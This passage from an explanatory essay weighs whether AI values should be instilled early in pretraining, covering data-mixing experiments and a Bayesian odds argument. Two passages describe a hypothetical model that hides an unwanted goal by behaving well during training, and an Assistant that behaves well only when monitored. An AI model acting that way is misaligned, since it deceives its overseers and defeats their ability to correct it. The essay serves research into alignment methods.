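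They also raised the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0 to 60 per cent, which barely changed the results on the dilemmas. This comes closer to a recovery test, since it varies the strength of the later training. But the added examples were about harmful requests and jailbreaks, where they did improve performance. Testing whether post-training can instil the missing values would require adding more examples about those values. The fine-tuning also included no preference training or reinforcement learning.

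The limited-repertoire argument is about what the training data contains, not when the model sees it. Marks and colleagues say that a developer could add the new characters in pretraining or in a separate midtraining stage. They are also unsure how complete their account is. They think it may become less accurate as developers scale up post-training, because long reinforcement learning could create behaviour that no character in the training text had. That would also mean post-training can do more, which would weaken the case for a critical period.

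### The Bayesian case for more data

Some people who favour aligned pretraining data reason in Bayesian terms, and the formal version of *the persona selection model* is also Bayesian. On this view, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and each post-training example raises the probability of those that would have answered that way. Documents about well-behaved AI would make a well-behaved Assistant more likely from the start, leaving less for post-training to correct.

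For a hypothesis $h$ about the Assistant and pieces of evidence $x_1,\dots,x_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid h)$$

Bayesian updating multiplies the likelihoods of the observations, so their order doesn't affect the result. This holds whenever the data is exchangeable, meaning that it has the same probability in any order under each hypothesis.

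As an invented example, suppose that the odds of the Assistant being honest, rather than lying when convenient, start at 1 to 3, and that each document is 1.02 times as likely if the Assistant is honest. After 100 documents the odds are $1.02^{100}/3$, or about 2.4 to 1 in favour of honesty, and after 200 they are about 17 to 1. The odds are the same whether the documents come first, last or scattered throughout training. If a post-training conversation is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.2, about 11 conversations shift the odds as much as 100 documents.

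The Bayesian argument therefore supports using more data about values, and more informative data, but not using it earlier. It is also incompatible with a critical period, because if training approximates ideal updating on exchangeable data, the order of the data makes no difference. If a critical period does exist, training departs from ideal updating, and anyone arguing for instilling values early has to rely on experiments to show in which direction.

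Training departs from strict Bayesian conditioning. Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of data added late in training changed a base model more than did ten times as much data spread throughout training, the opposite of an early advantage. Marks and colleagues also think the strict view of fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Alexander's trapped priors would support the advocates of instilling values early, because the order of evidence matters if an early belief distorts what comes later. That can't easily happen in pretraining, where the document determines the next token. The lower the probability the model gave that token, the larger the correction to its prediction.

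A critical period for values is more plausible in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on answers it writes itself. Tice and colleagues raise the possibility that a model picks up an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognises that it is in training and behaves well to protect the goal, so that training rewards the pretence. They suggest that starting post-training with good tendencies might prevent this, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, developers need to instil those tendencies before reinforcement learning starts, which they could do either in midtraining or from the beginning of pretraining.

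An honest Assistant and one that behaves well only when someone is checking give the same answers in every monitored conversation. The likelihood ratio in the formula is therefore 1 for each of these conversations, and no number of them can change the odds. Documents about AI systems that behave well when nobody is watching could change the odds, at whatever stage of training the model reads them.

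### Values before concepts

A model can't learn a value before it has the concepts that the value involves. At the first update its weights are random, so a story about an AI system that admits a mistake teaches it little more than which words are common. Aydin and colleagues accept that basic language ability must come first. They propose training first on simple definitions of honesty, then on historical cases of corruption, and finally on ethical dilemmas in fields such as medicine and law.

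Taken literally, "from token zero" can't be right, but nearly all of pretraining is still available for value data. Olmo 3 could separate moral from neutral text after 1,000 updates, which at its batch size is about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of its pretraining.

A model may need more training before it can learn more demanding values. In the smaller models that Minder and colleagues trained, comments throughout pretraining improved the dilemma score by only about 2 points over a model trained without comments, compared with 18 points in the larger models. One explanation is that the smaller models never understood the dilemmas well enough to apply the comments to them. A critical period for this kind of value would have to open after the model can understand the value and close before post-training, and nobody has looked for such a period.

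### If the window were real

A critical period that fixed good values in place would also fix mistakes. Advocates of instilling values early tend not to mention this drawback. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to commit to a set of values at the outset, and that nobody knows how to state such a set precisely.

They suggest that an existing model could rewrite the training data for a new one, passing on its values along with its knowledge. They expect the values to be harder to subvert in the student than in the teacher. Any blind spot the teacher has would presumably also be passed on and be harder to correct in the student. Minder and colleagues had a language model write their 51 million comments. They checked samples and tuned the instructions, but no team of people could read all the comments.

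Small choices about the data also had effects that would be hard to predict. When Minder and colleagues added reasons for refusing to the comments, models did better on the dilemmas but worse on the constitution and on jailbreaks. When the comments were in the third person, most of the benefit on the constitution disappeared. They ran these tests on the smaller models, where the dilemma results hardly differed between methods. A developer who relied on small-scale trials would therefore miss some mistakes until the full-sized run, where they would become permanent if the critical period closed before they were corrected.

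Tice and colleagues note that anyone can use a method for shaping values to instil bad ones. Someone else could correct an openly released model with bad values if later training could still change them, but with a true critical period, they would have to train a new model.

### Reasons that don't need a window

Pretraining has room for more value data than post-training does. Minder and colleagues used about 170 times as many comments as fine-tuning conversations, and the comments still made up only 0.55 per cent of the training tokens. If the effect of value data grows with its amount, as the Bayesian argument suggests, a developer may want more than fits in post-training.

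Pretraining also covers more situations than post-training, which consists mostly of conversations between a user and an assistant. Web text includes court cases, recipes and family quarrels. Minder and colleagues found that comments on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than comments on only one kind, which suggests that variety helps. But variety doesn't explain why early comments worked better in their main experiment, because the midtraining models were trained on the same comments on the same documents.

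Adding comments during pretraining still has a practical advantage, because it avoids processing the same documents twice. A comment makes sense only after the passage it discusses, so to add comments late, Minder and colleagues had to run the annotated documents through the model again, about 55 billion tokens of context for 2.7 billion tokens of comments.

One argument against instilling values early is that any change to value data used throughout pretraining requires a new run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time for each model that Tice and colleagues trained. A developer could instead revise the data in midtraining until it works, then spread the finished version through the pretraining of the next model.
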